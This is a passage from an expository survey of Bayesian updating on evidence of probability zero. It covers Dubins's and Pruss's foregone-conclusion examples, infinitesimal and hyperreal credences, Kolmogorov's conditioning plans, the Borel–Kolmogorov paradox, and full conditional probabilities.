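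Jaynes objected that the two calculations use different priors. In the first, all sequences of tosses are equally likely, and in the second, all records are. After 40 tosses, a particular record of length 20 can come from about 10^14 sequences, while a record of length 40 can come from only one. If the number of tosses is known and the sequences are equally likely, averaging over the earlier records must give the same probability as averaging over the final ones, and that probability is at most 1/4. His criticism is persuasive for this example, because the description of repeated independent tosses gives no reason to treat all records as equally likely.

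The same treatment makes Dubins's example look much less strange. Replace procedure A with a fair lottery on the numbers from 1 to 1,000. The posterior is then

P(A|n) = 2^n / (2^n + 1,000) for n up to 1,000.

Seeing the number 3 reduces the agent's credence in A to about 0.008, but seeing 20 raises it to about 0.999. Small numbers favour B, and numbers from 10 up favour A. The weighted average of the posteriors is exactly 1/2, and the agent has good reason to look. With a million tickets, the dividing line moves up to about 20.

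But following Jaynes's rule does not remove the paradox. If procedure A has N tickets, the prior of A is 1/2 for every N, so its limit is 1/2. The posterior after seeing the number 3 is 8 / (8 + N), which tends to 0, as does the posterior after seeing any other fixed number. This calculation takes the limits only after all the arithmetic is done, yet the result is Dubins's example. For each N some numbers do support A, but these numbers grow with N, and no number supports A in the limit. Similarly, in Jaynes's own grid, the conditional probability given any fixed column tends to 1, while the unconditional probability tends to 1/2 or 3/4.

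Regazzini's account gives the general reason, which is that a limit of coherent probabilities is also coherent in de Finetti's sense but need not be countably additive, even if every probability in the sequence is. Jaynes was therefore wrong to treat failures of conglomerability as errors of calculation. His advice is sound when the infinite lottery stands in for a very large finite one, as it would for any machine that displays numbers on a screen of limited size. An agent should then use the finite model, look at the number and trust its resulting beliefs.

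The agent may not know N, the number of tickets in procedure A. If its probabilities for the possible values of N add up to 1, its credences are countably additive and the foregone conclusion disappears. But the agent must then be 99 per cent confident that N lies below some particular finite bound, however little it knows about procedure A. De Finetti had refused to impose this kind of opinion on someone drawing a ticket from his lottery.

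## Infinitesimal probabilities as a repair (1980 to 2018)

Dubins's agent becomes certain of procedure B because every number has probability zero under procedure A. One might try to avoid this by giving each number an infinitesimal probability under A. Philosophers had already proposed infinitesimal probabilities for other reasons, mainly so that an agent could keep every possibility open and learn about it in the ordinary way. Infinitesimals serve those purposes fairly well, but they do not stop the agent's credence in A from collapsing.

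### The case for regularity

David Lewis and Brian Skyrms both argued for regularity in 1980. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, reconstructs their arguments and rejects them.

Lewis started from the idea that an agent should be able to learn anything it regards as possible, such as that the pointer on the circle has stopped at a particular point. The ratio formula gives no new credences if that outcome has probability zero, but it works as usual if the probability is infinitesimal.

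Lewis also worried about giving hypotheses a prior of zero, since the ratio formula can never raise it. An agent that gave a possible hypothesis a prior of zero would, in Lewis's words, "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence".

Skyrms added a betting argument. Someone with credence zero in A should consider zero a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if A is true. She should therefore be willing to give the ticket away. But if A is possible, she might then lose a dollar, and she cannot gain anything.

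Abner Shimony had already proposed regularity in 1955, under the name "strict coherence". According to Wenmackers, in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, he knew that it required infinitesimal betting prices when there are infinitely many possibilities. De Finetti had considered infinitesimal probabilities in 1936 but decided to keep to the real numbers.

Another motive for infinitesimal probabilities is to distinguish the improbable from the impossible. Wenmackers (2024), in *Remote Possibilities in Branching Time Structures*, notes that an infinitely long possible future typically has a prior of zero, even though it could happen. The distinction can also affect choices. If each ticket in de Finetti's lottery has zero probability of winning, its expected value is zero however large the prize, so an agent that chooses by expected value should not care whether it holds one.

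### How the hyperreals work

The logician Abraham Robinson gave infinitesimals a rigorous foundation in the 1960s. One way to construct the hyperreals starts from infinite sequences of real numbers. The sequence 5, 5, 5, ... represents the number 5. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... represents an infinitesimal, and 1, 2, 3, ... represents an infinite integer. Arithmetic proceeds term by term. Multiplying the last two sequences gives 1, 1, 1, ..., so the two numbers are reciprocals.

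One hyperreal is smaller than another if its terms are smaller at a "large" set of positions. The infinitesimal above is smaller than 0.01 because its terms are below 0.01 everywhere after the hundredth position. Whether 0, 1, 0, 1, ... is smaller than 1/2 depends on whether the odd or the even positions form the large set. A free ultrafilter is a consistent way of deciding which sets are large. Exactly one of any set of positions and its complement is large, and no finite set is large. Mathematicians can use a form of the axiom of choice to prove that free ultrafilters exist, but nobody can write one down explicitly.

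The resulting numbers obey every first-order law of the real numbers, but not every law about sets. Every non-empty set of ordinary positive integers has a smallest member, but there is no smallest infinite integer, because if M is infinite then so is M − 1. The law carries over only to internal sets, which are those that can be represented by sequences of ordinary sets. The integers from 1 up to some infinite integer N form an internal set, while the ordinary integers form an external set, to which the law does not apply.

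This distinction matters for deference because it affects when the law of total probability holds. The law holds for any finite number of cells, so it also holds for N cells when N is infinite, if the list of cells is internal. It need not hold when there is one cell for each ordinary integer.

### Non-Archimedean probability

In *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018) defend a theory of infinitesimal probability that applies to lotteries on the ordinary integers. They call it non-Archimedean because it uses positive numbers so small that no finite number of copies adds up to 1. They wanted a theory that satisfies regularity, gives every set of outcomes a probability, and can describe a fair lottery on a set of any size. They also wanted "perfect additivity", which means that the probability that one of a collection of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum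 of their probabilities, however many events there are.

Their construction starts with finite sets of tickets. In a fair lottery, the probability of an event given that the winner belongs to a particular finite set is the proportion of tickets in that set whose winning would make the event occur. The event's unconditional probability is a generalised limit of these proportions over all finite sets of tickets. An ultrafilter determines the limit, which may be a hyperreal number.

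In de Finetti's lottery, each ticket then has probability 1/α, where α is an infinite number that serves as the count of the tickets. If the agent learns that the winner is 1, 2 or 3, its credence in ticket 1 becomes (1/α) / (3/α) = 1/3, as one would expect. Removing a ticket from a set makes the set less probable, if only by an infinitesimal amount.

Some probabilities depend on the choice of ultrafilter. The even numbers, for example, have a probability of 1/2 under some ultrafilters and infinitesimally less under others. The difference can be much larger for sets whose share of the first n integers does not converge as n grows, such as the numbers that begin with the digit 1. Benci and colleagues suggest considering all the suitable probability functions and relying on what they have in common.

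### The foregone conclusion returns

In the infinitesimal version of Dubins's example, procedure A gives each positive integer the same infinitesimal probability ε, and everything else stays the same. The ratio formula gives

P(A|n) = (1/2 × ε) / (1/2 × ε + 1/2 × 2^−n) = ε / (ε + 2^−n).

This is less than 2^n × ε. If n is 3, the agent's credence in A falls below 8ε. If n is 100, it falls below 2^100 × ε, which is still infinitesimal. The agent therefore knows in advance that it will become all but certain of B.

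Alexander Pruss presented this argument in a blog post and then in a journal article. Pruss (2012) notes in *Infinite lotteries and infinitesimal probabilities* that the tickets in A need not be equally probable, as long as each has an infinitesimal probability. The prior of B can be any number that is neither zero nor infinitesimal. In Pruss's version, a fair coin selects the procedure, and the experimenter decides beforehand which procedure goes with heads. The experimenter can therefore make the agent almost certain of heads, or of tails, just by truthfully announcing the number.

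The agent meets all of Lewis's requirements. It gives every possible number a positive probability, it can update on any of them by the ratio formula, and it never rules out A completely. But it has the same reason as before to avoid the evidence. If offered a choice between the dollar ticket on A and a sure 40 cents, it would still pay up to 10 cents not to look.

Infinitesimals restore one form of Reflection, because each number now leads to a different later credence in A. If the agent supposes that its later credence will be ε / (ε + 1/8), it can infer that the number will be 3, and its present credence in A given the number 3 is exactly that value. The agent thus satisfies van Fraassen's value form, which Dubins's original agent violates. It still violates the interval form, because all its possible later credences in A are infinitesimal and its present one is 1/2. The value form implies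 the interval form when there are finitely many possible later credences, but the proof relies on adding up their probabilities, and here there are infinitely many, one for each ordinary integer.

### Where the favourable evidence goes

The finite version of the example, this time with a million tickets in procedure A, shows what has gone wrong. For n up to 1,000,000,

P(A|n) = 2^n / (2^n + 1,000,000).

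| Number observed | Credence in A afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 0.999 |

The expected future credence is exactly 1/2. Each number n up to a million contributes P(n) × P(A|n) = P(A and n) = 1/2,000,000, and there are a million such numbers. A larger number can come only from B, so it contributes nothing. The numbers from 1 to 19, which lower the agent's credence, together contribute less than 0.00001. Almost all of the agent's credence in A therefore comes from the possibility of seeing a number of 20 or more.

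With 10^100 tickets, the evidence switches from favoring B to favoring A at 333. The expected future credence is still 1/2, because there are always enough numbers beyond that point to balance those before it.

Now let the number of tickets be infinite, but choose it from the hyperreal integers, say N = 2^M for some infinite integer M. The formula becomes

P(A|n) = 2^n / (2^n + 2^M) = 1 / (1 + 2^(M − n)).

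The crossover is at M, where the agent's credence in A would stay at exactly 1/2. It would be about 0.001 at M − 10, about 0.999 at M + 10, and infinitesimal at every ordinary integer, as in Pruss's example. The expected future credence is still exactly 1/2, because the sum now runs over an internal list of cells, so the finite result carries over.

An agent that might observe any of these integers, including the infinite ones, has good reason to trust its updates. The number will almost certainly be infinite if A is operating, because the share of tickets up to any ordinary k is k/N, which is infinitesimal, and it will almost certainly be small if B is operating. An ordinary integer is therefore excellent evidence for B, and the agent is right to become nearly certain of B when it sees one. It also has about an even chance of seeing an infinite integer and becoming nearly certain of A. Good's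 theorem applies to this agent, as it does in the finite case. When choosing between the dollar ticket and the sure 40 cents, the agent expects about 70 cents if it looks first and 50 cents if it does not.

Pruss's agent is certain that the number will be an ordinary integer whichever procedure is operating, so it can receive the evidence that favours B but not the evidence that would favour A. If an agent with the hyperreal lottery learned only that the number was ordinary, it would become almost certain of B before hearing which number it was. Pruss's agent starts with that information and still gives A a credence of 1/2, so no possible observation can offset the fall in that credence.

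In 1987 the mathematician Edward Nelson built a theory of probability that uses only lists of possibilities whose length is an infinite integer. It avoids the foregone conclusion, but as Wenmackers notes, it cannot assign probabilities to a lottery on the ordinary integers. Like Jaynes's finite models, it therefore helps only when the infinite lottery stands in for a very large finite one.

### Stronger forms of additivity

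Countable additivity prevents Dubins's example when probabilities are real numbers. Pruss (2012), in *Countable additivity*, explains why a rule that covers only sequences of events is enough in that case. At most ten exclusive events can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have a probability of 1/100 or more, and so on. All the cells with positive probability can therefore be arranged in a sequence, and countable additivity guarantees conglomerability for partitions made up of such cells. This argument fails for hyperreals, because more cells than fit in a sequence can have infinitesimal probabilities. Pruss concludes that hyperreals would require something stronger than countable additivity.

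Perfect additivity might seem to be what is missing. Yet Pruss (2012), in *Why infinitesimals are too small to help with infinite lotteries*, observes that conglomerability fails in any fair lottery on the natural numbers with infinitesimal probabilities, even without a second procedure. A simple way to see this is to sort the tickets into groups of three, each with two odd numbers and one even number:

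{1, 3, 2}, {5, 7, 4}, {9, 11, 6}, ...

Every positive integer appears exactly once. If the agent learns which group contains the winner, its credence that the winner is even becomes ε/3ε = 1/3, whichever group it is. But one can also sort the tickets into groups with two even numbers and one odd number:

{2, 4, 1}, {6, 8, 3}, {10, 12, 5}, ...

If the agent learned which of these groups contains the winner, its credence would be 2/3. Its present credence cannot equal both 1/3 and 2/3, so at least one of the two experiments leads to a foregone conclusion. If its present credence is about 1/2, which is the natural value, both experiments do.

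With a million tickets, the odd numbers would run out after 250,000 groups of the first kind, leaving 250,000 even numbers over. If one of those won, the agent would become certain of "even". Its later credences would therefore average 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2. With a ticket for every ordinary integer, no even numbers are left over.

This problem affects the theory of Benci and colleagues. Each group of the first kind has probability 3/α and contains one even number, and by their count there are about α/2 even numbers, so the groups would have a total probability of 3/2. Benci and colleagues can reject that calculation because they do not accept that two sets have the same size whenever their members can be paired off. They hold instead that a set is always larger than any of its proper parts, which conflicts with the pairing principle for infinite sets. But without the pairing principle,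 they cannot add up the groups by counting one even number for each, as the proof of conglomerability would require.

Benci and colleagues leave Pruss's version of Dubins's example for another occasion. Their last axiom excludes it if the outcomes are pairs of a procedure and a number. The axiom requires the probability of any event, given any finite set of outcomes, to be a real number, but in Pruss's example the probability of A given that the number is 3 is a positive infinitesimal. Excluding the example seems an unsatisfactory way to avoid the problem, because they want to represent every conceptually possible case of chance. If both lotteries are possible, it is hard to see why a coin toss could not choose between them.

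### Williamson's coins

Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that some possible events must have probability zero even if infinitesimals are available. A fair coin is tossed once a second for ever, starting at second 1, and another fair coin starts at second 2. Consider three events:

- F: the first coin lands heads every time.
- G: the first coin lands heads every time from second 2 onwards.
- H: the second coin lands heads every time.

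F requires both G and heads at second 1, so P(F) = P(G)/2. The coins go through the same kind of process at different times, so it seems that P(F) = P(H). From second 2 onwards they do so at the same time, so it also seems that P(G) = P(H). If both equalities hold, P(F) = P(G), so P(F) = P(F)/2 and P(F) must be zero.

Ruth Weintraub replied in 2008 that F and H need not be equally probable, because the tosses from second 2 onwards are only part of the series that began at second 1. Benci and colleagues agree but think her answer is incomplete. In their view, one must first choose a set of outcomes and then keep to it. Describing the tosses from second 2 onwards with the same labels as the full series gives a second model, and the same event can have different probabilities in the two models. Within a single model, G is always twice as probable as F.

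The reply is consistent, but it means giving up a natural symmetry. The pointer on the circle raises the same difficulty, as Benci and colleagues acknowledge. If one marks a point on a circle of radius 1, marks another a distance of 1 clockwise along the edge, and so on forever, the marks never coincide, because the circumference is 2π, an irrational number. Turning the set of marks clockwise by a distance of 1 moves each mark to the next one, so the turned set contains every mark except the first. If turning a set never changes its probability, the first mark must have probability zero. Regularity therefore requires that turning some sets makes them less probable, even though the pointer favours no direction.

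Easwaran adds a difficulty about the size of P(F). Suppose the first coin could also be tossed at infinitely late times, up to some infinite integer N. The probability of heads on all N tosses seems to be 2^−N. That outcome includes heads on every ordinary toss, so P(F) must be at least 2^−N. But for any infinitesimal, there is an infinite N small enough that 2^−N is larger. P(F) would then have to be larger than every infinitesimal and smaller than every positive real number, and no such number exists. Easwaran traces the problem to the fact that the ordinary tosses form an external set. The same fact causes the trouble in Pruss's version of Dubins's example.

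Pruss used a similar argument against fair lotteries in 2014. Whatever infinitesimal probability ε each ordinary ticket has, there is an infinite M much smaller than 1/ε. A lottery on the numbers from 1 to M includes all the ordinary tickets and more, yet each of its tickets seems to have probability 1/M, which is larger than ε, so adding tickets would make each one more likely to win. Benci and colleagues answer both arguments by rejecting the values 2^−N and 1/M. These values come from theories like Nelson's, which do not cover the ordinary integers, and applying Benci and colleagues' own theory to the larger set gives smaller probabilities. This removes the contradiction, but the probability of a ticket in an infinite lottery then depends on which theory one uses.

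### Choosing the numbers

Another dispute concerns which system of hyperreals to use, since there are many of different sizes. Pruss argued in 2013 that no single system can secure regularity for every set of possibilities, because there is always a set with more members than the system has numbers. The members of such a set can be arranged in a well-ordered list, and for each place in the list there is the event that the outcome comes before it. Each later place gives a larger event, which must have a higher probability if every outcome has a positive one. But there are more such events than numbers, so some outcomes must have probability zero.

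Alan Hájek gave a related argument about a target whose points are all the hyperreals between 0 and 1. If a point has an infinitesimal probability ε, it lies in some interval of length ε/2. If all parts of the target are equally likely to be hit, that interval should have probability ε/2, which is less than the probability of the point inside it.

Thomas Hofweber replied that in each case one can choose a larger number system with smaller infinitesimals. He saw nothing wrong with this, because the range of numbers needed to measure something depends on what is being measured. Hájek objected that this abandons anything like Kolmogorov's framework, which fixes the range of probabilities in advance. He also held that only the real numbers have a clear notion of adding infinitely many probabilities. Benci and colleagues side with Hofweber and construct their numbers from the set of outcomes.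 They point out that finite cases are similar, since the probabilities for a fair die need only fractions.

Hofweber's answer seems good enough if the possibilities are fixed. Pruss's argument shows that no single number system works for every set of possibilities, but Hofweber needs only that each set has some system that works for it. However, an agent that later considers many more possibilities might have to change number systems, which would make its earlier and later credences harder to compare.

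Another complaint, which Hájek made in 2003, is that nobody can say which infinitesimal is the probability of a given event. Bottazzi and Katz reply in *Infinite Lotteries, Spinners, Applicability of Hyperreals* that one can avoid an arbitrary choice of system, for example by using the one Vladimir Kanovei and Saharon Shelah defined in 2004. Pruss (2018) discusses the same complaint in *Underdetermination of infinitesimal probabilities*.

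Fixing the system does not settle which infinitesimals to use within it. Let st(x) be the real number closest to x, and replace every probability P(A) with

P*(A) = st(P(A)) + 2 × (P(A) − st(P(A))).

This doubles every infinitesimal part, so that ε becomes 2ε and 1 − ε becomes 1 − 2ε. The new probabilities still satisfy regularity and finite additivity, and they rank all events in the same order as before. An agent's judgements about which events are more probable therefore cannot determine whether a ticket's probability is ε or 2ε.

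### Easwaran and the numerical fallacy

Easwaran thinks the case for infinitesimals rests on a mistake he calls the numerical fallacy. Lewis and Skyrms assumed that if two states of belief differ, the numbers that represent them must differ too. But a representation of an agent's beliefs also includes the set of possibilities the agent recognises, and it can include conditional credences not calculated from unconditional ones. Easwaran argues that these can do everything regularity was meant to do.

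In his argument about evidence, Lewis assumes that conditional credences come from the ratio formula. If they are basic, as in a full conditional probability, an agent can learn something that had probability zero, and can come to believe a hypothesis that had probability zero, provided that the agent's evidence also had probability zero. Easwaran concedes that this restriction may look strange, but a parallel one applies to hypotheses with infinitesimal priors. If such evidence can never arrive, it is not stubborn to keep disbelieving the hypothesis.

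To answer Skyrms, Easwaran weakens the assumption about betting. A rational agent should be glad to buy a ticket below its expected value and to sell one above it, but need not be indifferent at exactly that value. If A has probability zero but is possible, the agent can refuse to give away a ticket on A, because doing so might lose money and cannot gain any. The usual Dutch book arguments still work, since a bookmaker with a guaranteed profit can give up a little of it to make each bet attractive.

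The set of possibilities also distinguishes improbable events from impossible ones. On one of Easwaran's proposals, an event is more likely than another if it has a higher probability or if it includes all the ways the other can happen and more. A possible event with probability zero is then more likely than an impossible one. For Williamson's coins, G is more likely than F because it includes F, although both have probability zero. The second coin's run of heads, H, is neither more nor less likely than F or G. This fits the intuitions behind Williamson's argument better than hyperreals do, because hyperreal probabilities would have to rank all three events in a single order.

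Easwaran also makes a more ambitious, positive argument that physical agents do not have infinitesimal credences in ordinary propositions, meaning those that do not mention hyperreals or something similar. He assumes that an agent's credences depend on the physical world and that real numbers can describe all physical quantities. Some function must then take a description of the world in real numbers and give the agent's credence in a particular proposition. If that credence were infinitesimal, the function would produce hyperreals from real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice do not settle whether any such function exists, and Easwaran finds it implausible that the link between an agent's physical state and its credences could be so complex.

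Benci and colleagues reply that a theory of probability should also apply to thought experiments, and should not depend on current physics or on what actual agents can believe. That is a fair answer if infinitesimals are a tool for describing imaginary lotteries, but it is less convincing as a defence of Lewis and Skyrms, who made regularity a requirement on rational agents. Easwaran accepts that hyperreals can be convenient for a theorist describing credences, as long as nobody assumes that every difference between hyperreals reflects a real difference in credence.

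For updating, the choice between infinitesimals and full conditional probabilities makes little difference. Vann McGee proved in 1994 that rounding hyperreal conditional probabilities to the nearest real number always gives a full conditional probability, and that every full conditional probability can be obtained this way. Joseph Halpern later showed that the infinitesimal differences can still affect choices. An agent whose credence in A is 1/2 + ε prefers a dollar if A is true to a dollar if A is false, but it would give up this preference for any real increase in the second prize, however small. No full conditional probability represents that pattern of choice. These differences are still too small to prevent a foregone conclusion. After the same rounding, Pruss's agent has credence 1/2 in A before it sees the number and 0 afterwards, as in Dubins's original example.

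## Evidence of probability zero under countable additivity (2001 to 2024)

Countable additivity rules out Dubins's example, but the ratio formula is still undefined in much more ordinary situations. Suppose a navigator measures her distance from a landmark to work out where her ship is. If distance varies continuously, she may have given positive probability to ranges of distances, such as 3 to 4 kilometres, but she gave probability zero to every exact distance. Whatever reading she gets, applying the ratio formula would mean dividing by zero. Rescorla (2023), in *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, calls updating on such evidence null updating and notes that statistics, physics, robotics and economics routinely rely on it.

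Earman, in *Believing the Unbelievable*, imagines an agent who wants to be a good Bayesian and asks what to do after observing an event to which she gave probability zero. Regularity cannot help her, because real-valued credences cannot satisfy it for a continuous quantity.

One might reply that no instrument reports infinitely many decimal places. A reading of 3.2 kilometres, give or take 10 metres, gives an interval with positive probability, so the ratio formula works as usual. Rescorla, in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, accepts that exact readings are an idealisation. He defends studying them because many sciences base models of estimation on them and use those models as benchmarks for more realistic ones.

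### Kolmogorov's plan for a whole experiment

Kolmogorov proposed a solution in the 1933 book that contains his axioms. He considered everything the agent might learn from an experiment and looked for one plan that covers all of it, rather than defining P(A|E) separately for each piece of evidence. A sigma-field represents the possible evidence. It is a collection of propositions that contains the negation of each member and the disjunction ("or") of any sequence of members. After the experiment, the agent knows whether each proposition in the collection is true.

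Suppose a machine makes a coin whose chance x of landing heads is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent will learn x exactly before anyone tosses the coin. The obvious plan is to adopt credence x in heads. Write C(A|x) for the credence in A that the agent plans to adopt on learning x. Kolmogorov imposed three conditions on such a plan:

- For each x, the new credences must obey the probability axioms, including countable additivity.
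- The new credences must depend only on what the agent has learned. Formally, for every number a, the proposition that the new credence in A is at most a must belong to the sigma-field. This condition is called measurability.
- For every proposition G in the sigma-field, P(A and G) must equal the integral of C(A|x) over the cases in which G is true, weighted by the prior. This is the integral formula.

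The integral formula extends the law of total probability. If G is certain to be true, the formula makes the agent's present credence in A equal to the agent's expected later credence in A. In the example, the average of x between 0 and 1 is 1/2, which is the agent's present credence in heads. Although each exact value of x has zero weight, each short interval has positive weight, and the integral is the limit of sums over ever shorter intervals.

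The other conditions exclude bad plans that have the right average. An agent that planned to keep credence 1/2 in heads whatever x was would also have an expected later credence of 1/2. But if G is the proposition that x is at most 1/2, the prior probability of G and heads together is 1/8, while this plan gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Another bad plan is to become certain of heads if the coin is going to land heads, and certain of tails otherwise. This plan satisfies the integral formula for every G, but it violates measurability because x does not reveal how the coin will land.

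Because an average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers averaged, a countably additive agent that follows one of Kolmogorov's plans is conglomerable in the partition it will learn about, even if that partition has uncountably many cells, and it cannot face a foregone conclusion there. Good's theorem also holds, with integrals in place of sums. Suppose the agent must choose between a ticket that pays a dollar on heads and a sure 50 cents. Either option is worth 50 cents now. If the agent learns x first, it will take the ticket when x is above 1/2 and the sure 50 cents otherwise, which is worth 62.5 cents on average.

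The integral formula does not determine the response to any single reading of probability zero. The agent could plan to become certain of heads on learning that x is exactly 0.3, and every integral would stay the same. Rescorla admits that where the ratio formula does not apply, Kolmogorov's conditions allow infinitely many plans if they allow any, and suggests that further constraints may be needed. In the coin example, requiring that small changes in x make only small changes in the new credence would leave only the obvious plan for heads.

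Occasionally no suitable plan exists. *Improper Regular Conditional Distributions* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane 2001) describes the standard textbook example, in which a number is chosen uniformly between 0 and 1 and the agent also has a credence about whether it belongs to a set too irregular to have a length in the usual sense. For each proposition separately, some function satisfies the integral formula. But each function is allowed exceptions of probability zero, and these accumulate so that no choice of functions gives coherent credences for nearly every number. Such cases hardly ever arise in scientific practice.

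### A random point on a sphere

Kolmogorov's theory has a more famous peculiarity, the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. An agent knows that a point has been chosen at random on a globe, with regions of equal area equally likely. Half the surface lies within 30 degrees of the equator, so the agent's credence that the point is there should be 1/2. The agent then learns that the point lies on the circle formed by the Greenwich meridian and the meridian opposite it. This circle has no area, so its prior probability was zero.

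Suppose the agent will learn which circle through the poles contains the point. The globe looks the same from every such circle, so the agent should respond to each in the same way. Its possible new credences must average 1/2, so its new credence is 1/2 whichever circle it learns.

But the agent might instead have been going to learn how far the point was from the plane of the Greenwich circle, and on which side. The cells of this partition are parallel circles, like the circles of latitude, with the Greenwich circle as their "equator". Turning the globe about the axis of these circles doesn't change the partition, so the agent should treat all points on the Greenwich circle alike. Two 60-degree arcs of that circle lie within the zone, so the new credence is 120/360 = 1/3.

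Thin slices of the globe make the difference easier to see. A slice between two neighbouring meridians narrows towards the poles, and exactly half its area lies within 30 degrees of the equator. A thin band centred on the Greenwich circle has the same width all the way round, and only about a third of its area lies in that zone. As the slices get thinner, both shrink to the same circle, but the proportions remain a half and about a third.

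The agent's expected later credence is 1/2 in both experiments. In the first, the later credence is 1/2 on every circle. In the second, it is 1/3 on the Greenwich circle but higher on circles further from it, and it reaches 1 on the smallest circles, which lie entirely within the zone. The two plans' disagreement on the Greenwich circle alone is therefore compatible with conglomerability. It shows that, in Kolmogorov's theory, the credence to adopt on learning that the point is on this circle depends on what else the experiment might have revealed.

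Kolmogorov pointed out that two experiments can produce this disagreement only on a set of probability zero. Seidenfeld and colleagues answer that it may become a problem of probability 1 when one considers enough experiments together. According to *Conglomerability, Disintegrability, and the Comparative Principle* (Stewart and Nielsen, 2021), Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld had earlier called the approach unacceptable for a statistician who is told that some event has occurred and must decide what to believe.

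This objection has force if the statistician has no idea how the information was obtained. But if the information came from a measurement, it seems right that the answer depends on the experiment. An imprecise instrument that measures longitude reveals a slice that narrows towards the poles, and one that measures distance from a plane reveals a band of nearly constant width. The ratio formula gives different answers for the slice and the band. An agent can defer to a later self that has credence 1/2 or to one that has credence 1/3, as long as the agent knows which instrument that self used.

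### Failing to be certain of what one has learned

After learning that something is true, an agent should give it credence 1. A plan that guarantees this is called proper. The ratio formula makes every plan proper, since P(E|E) = P(E)/P(E) = 1, but Kolmogorov's conditions do not. The 2001 paper examines how far from proper a plan can be while still meeting those conditions.

One of its examples again uses a number chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. This time the agent will learn, for every countable set of numbers, whether the chosen number belongs to it. A set with only one member is countable, so the answers identify the chosen number. Yet Kolmogorov's conditions require the agent, with probability 1, to leave its credences unchanged.

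The sigma-field of available evidence contains only countable sets of numbers, which have probability 0, and their complements, which have probability 1. The agent's later credence that the number is below 1/2 is measurable with respect to this sigma-field, so for every a, the proposition that this credence is at most a has probability 0 or 1. The later credence therefore takes a single value with probability 1. Its average must be 1/2, so that value is 1/2.

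An agent that followed such a plan and learned that the number was 1/3 would still have credence 1/2 that it was below 1/2. Its credence that the number was 1/3 would still be zero, so it would sell for a cent a ticket that pays a dollar if the number is 1/3. Measurability rules out the alternative plan of becoming certain that the number is below 1/2 whenever it is, because the numbers below 1/2 form neither a countable set nor the complement of one.

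The expectation form of Reflection holds here, since the agent expects its credences not to change. But the later self has received decisive evidence and made no use of it. A later self may therefore not be worth consulting even when the agent's present credences match its expected future ones.

The problem also arises with infinite sequences of coin tosses. A tail event is one that no finite number of tosses can affect, such as heads eventually ceasing to appear. If the coin is fair and the tosses are independent, every tail event has probability 0 or 1. An agent that learns which tail events are true can rule out every sequence that differs from the actual one in infinitely many tosses, yet its credences again stay the same with probability 1. Seidenfeld (2000), in *Remarks on the theory of conditional probability*, emphasises that the standard theory requires this result.

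The 2001 paper extends the result to a coin of unknown bias, where the agent learns everything about the sequence that does not depend on the order of finitely many tosses. The agent can infer the bias from the long-run share of heads, but it still gives probability zero to the set of sequences its evidence singles out. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2006), in *Correction. Improper Regular Conditional Distributions*, add conditions missing from the theorem behind this extension and correct its proof. The coin example meets these conditions.

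Most of this trouble does not arise with ordinary measurements. If a countable list of yes-or-no questions generates the sigma-field, any plan that satisfies Kolmogorov's conditions is proper except on a set of probability zero. Such a list generates the navigator's evidence, because the answers to "is the distance less than q kilometres?" for every fraction q determine the distance. No countable list generates the evidence in the random-number example.

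Rescorla therefore thinks the worst cases have little to do with agents like us. He follows Easwaran, who called such sigma-fields "irrelevant for probability as degree of belief" because only a mind far more complex than ours could grasp them. Tail events are common in probability theory, but Rescorla knows of no scientific model of changing credences that uses all of them as evidence. This is a good defence of deferring to a later self who has read an instrument, though it means accepting that Kolmogorov's theory does not cover every conceivable learner.

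A smaller difficulty remains even for evidence with a countable list of questions. The exceptions have probability zero, but an agent that might be deceived about its evidence could still fear ending up in one. Rescorla imagines a demon that makes the agent certain of the reading for which its plan breaks down. He also shows that the usual setting of Bayesian statistics, where the unknown quantity and the observation are separate variables, allows a plan without exceptions, which avoids the problem. In other settings, giving up the integral formula would not help. A theorem of Ramachandran implies that, for evidence with a countable list of questions, if any plan that satisfies the first two conditions is proper everywhere, then so is some plan that also satisfies the integral formula. Berti, Dreassi and Rigo, in *A Notion of Conditional Probability and Some of Its Consequences*, instead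 require properness and drop measurability, the condition that ruled out the obvious plan for the random number.

### Full conditional probabilities

De Finetti, Karl Popper and Dubins instead treated P(A|E) as basic, with no need for a surrounding experiment. Easwaran's chapter in *The Open Handbook of Formal Epistemology* (edited by Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2019) presents this approach and Kolmogorov's as the two main competing accounts of conditioning on events of probability zero.

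Given any non-empty E, the credences in a full conditional probability are finitely additive and E has credence 1. They also obey a multiplication rule:

P(A and B|E) = P(A|B and E) × P(B|E), whenever B and E can both be true.

This is the ratio formula with the division removed, so it remains meaningful when P(B|E) is zero. An agent with such credences is always certain of what it has learned and has a single credence given the Greenwich circle. Dubins showed that many partial assignments of conditional probabilities, including every plan whose average matches the prior, can be extended to full ones.

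On the globe, suppose the agent regards equal arcs of any great circle as equally likely, given that the point lies on that circle. Its credence in the zone within 30 degrees of the equator is then 1/3 given any circle through the poles. These circles meet only at the poles, which can form their own cell of the partition. An agent about to learn which circle contains the point is therefore practically certain that its credence in the zone will fall from 1/2 to 1/3. If the point is a pole, the agent's credence will fall to 0, because both poles lie outside the zone. Every possible later credence is thus at most 1/3, so conglomerability fails even though the agent's unconditional credences are countably additive.

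The agent could avoid this failure by adopting credence 1/2 given each circle through the poles. It would then have to regard some arcs of a circle as more probable than others of the same length, although nothing about the circle itself distinguishes them.

Such adjustments cannot work for every partition. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016), in *Nonconglomerability for Countably Additive Measures That Are Not κ-Additive*, extended their 1984 theorem about countable partitions to uncountable ones. Suppose a countably additive probability gives zero to each of κ exclusive events, where κ is uncountable, but gives their union a positive probability. Then its full conditional probabilities are not conglomerable in some partition with at most κ cells.

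The theorem also assumes that enough sets have probabilities for the proof to construct the partition, and that κ is not weakly inaccessible. Weakly inaccessible numbers are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove that any exist. Under these assumptions, the theorem covers the pointer on the circle, because each stopping point has probability zero and all the points together have probability 1.

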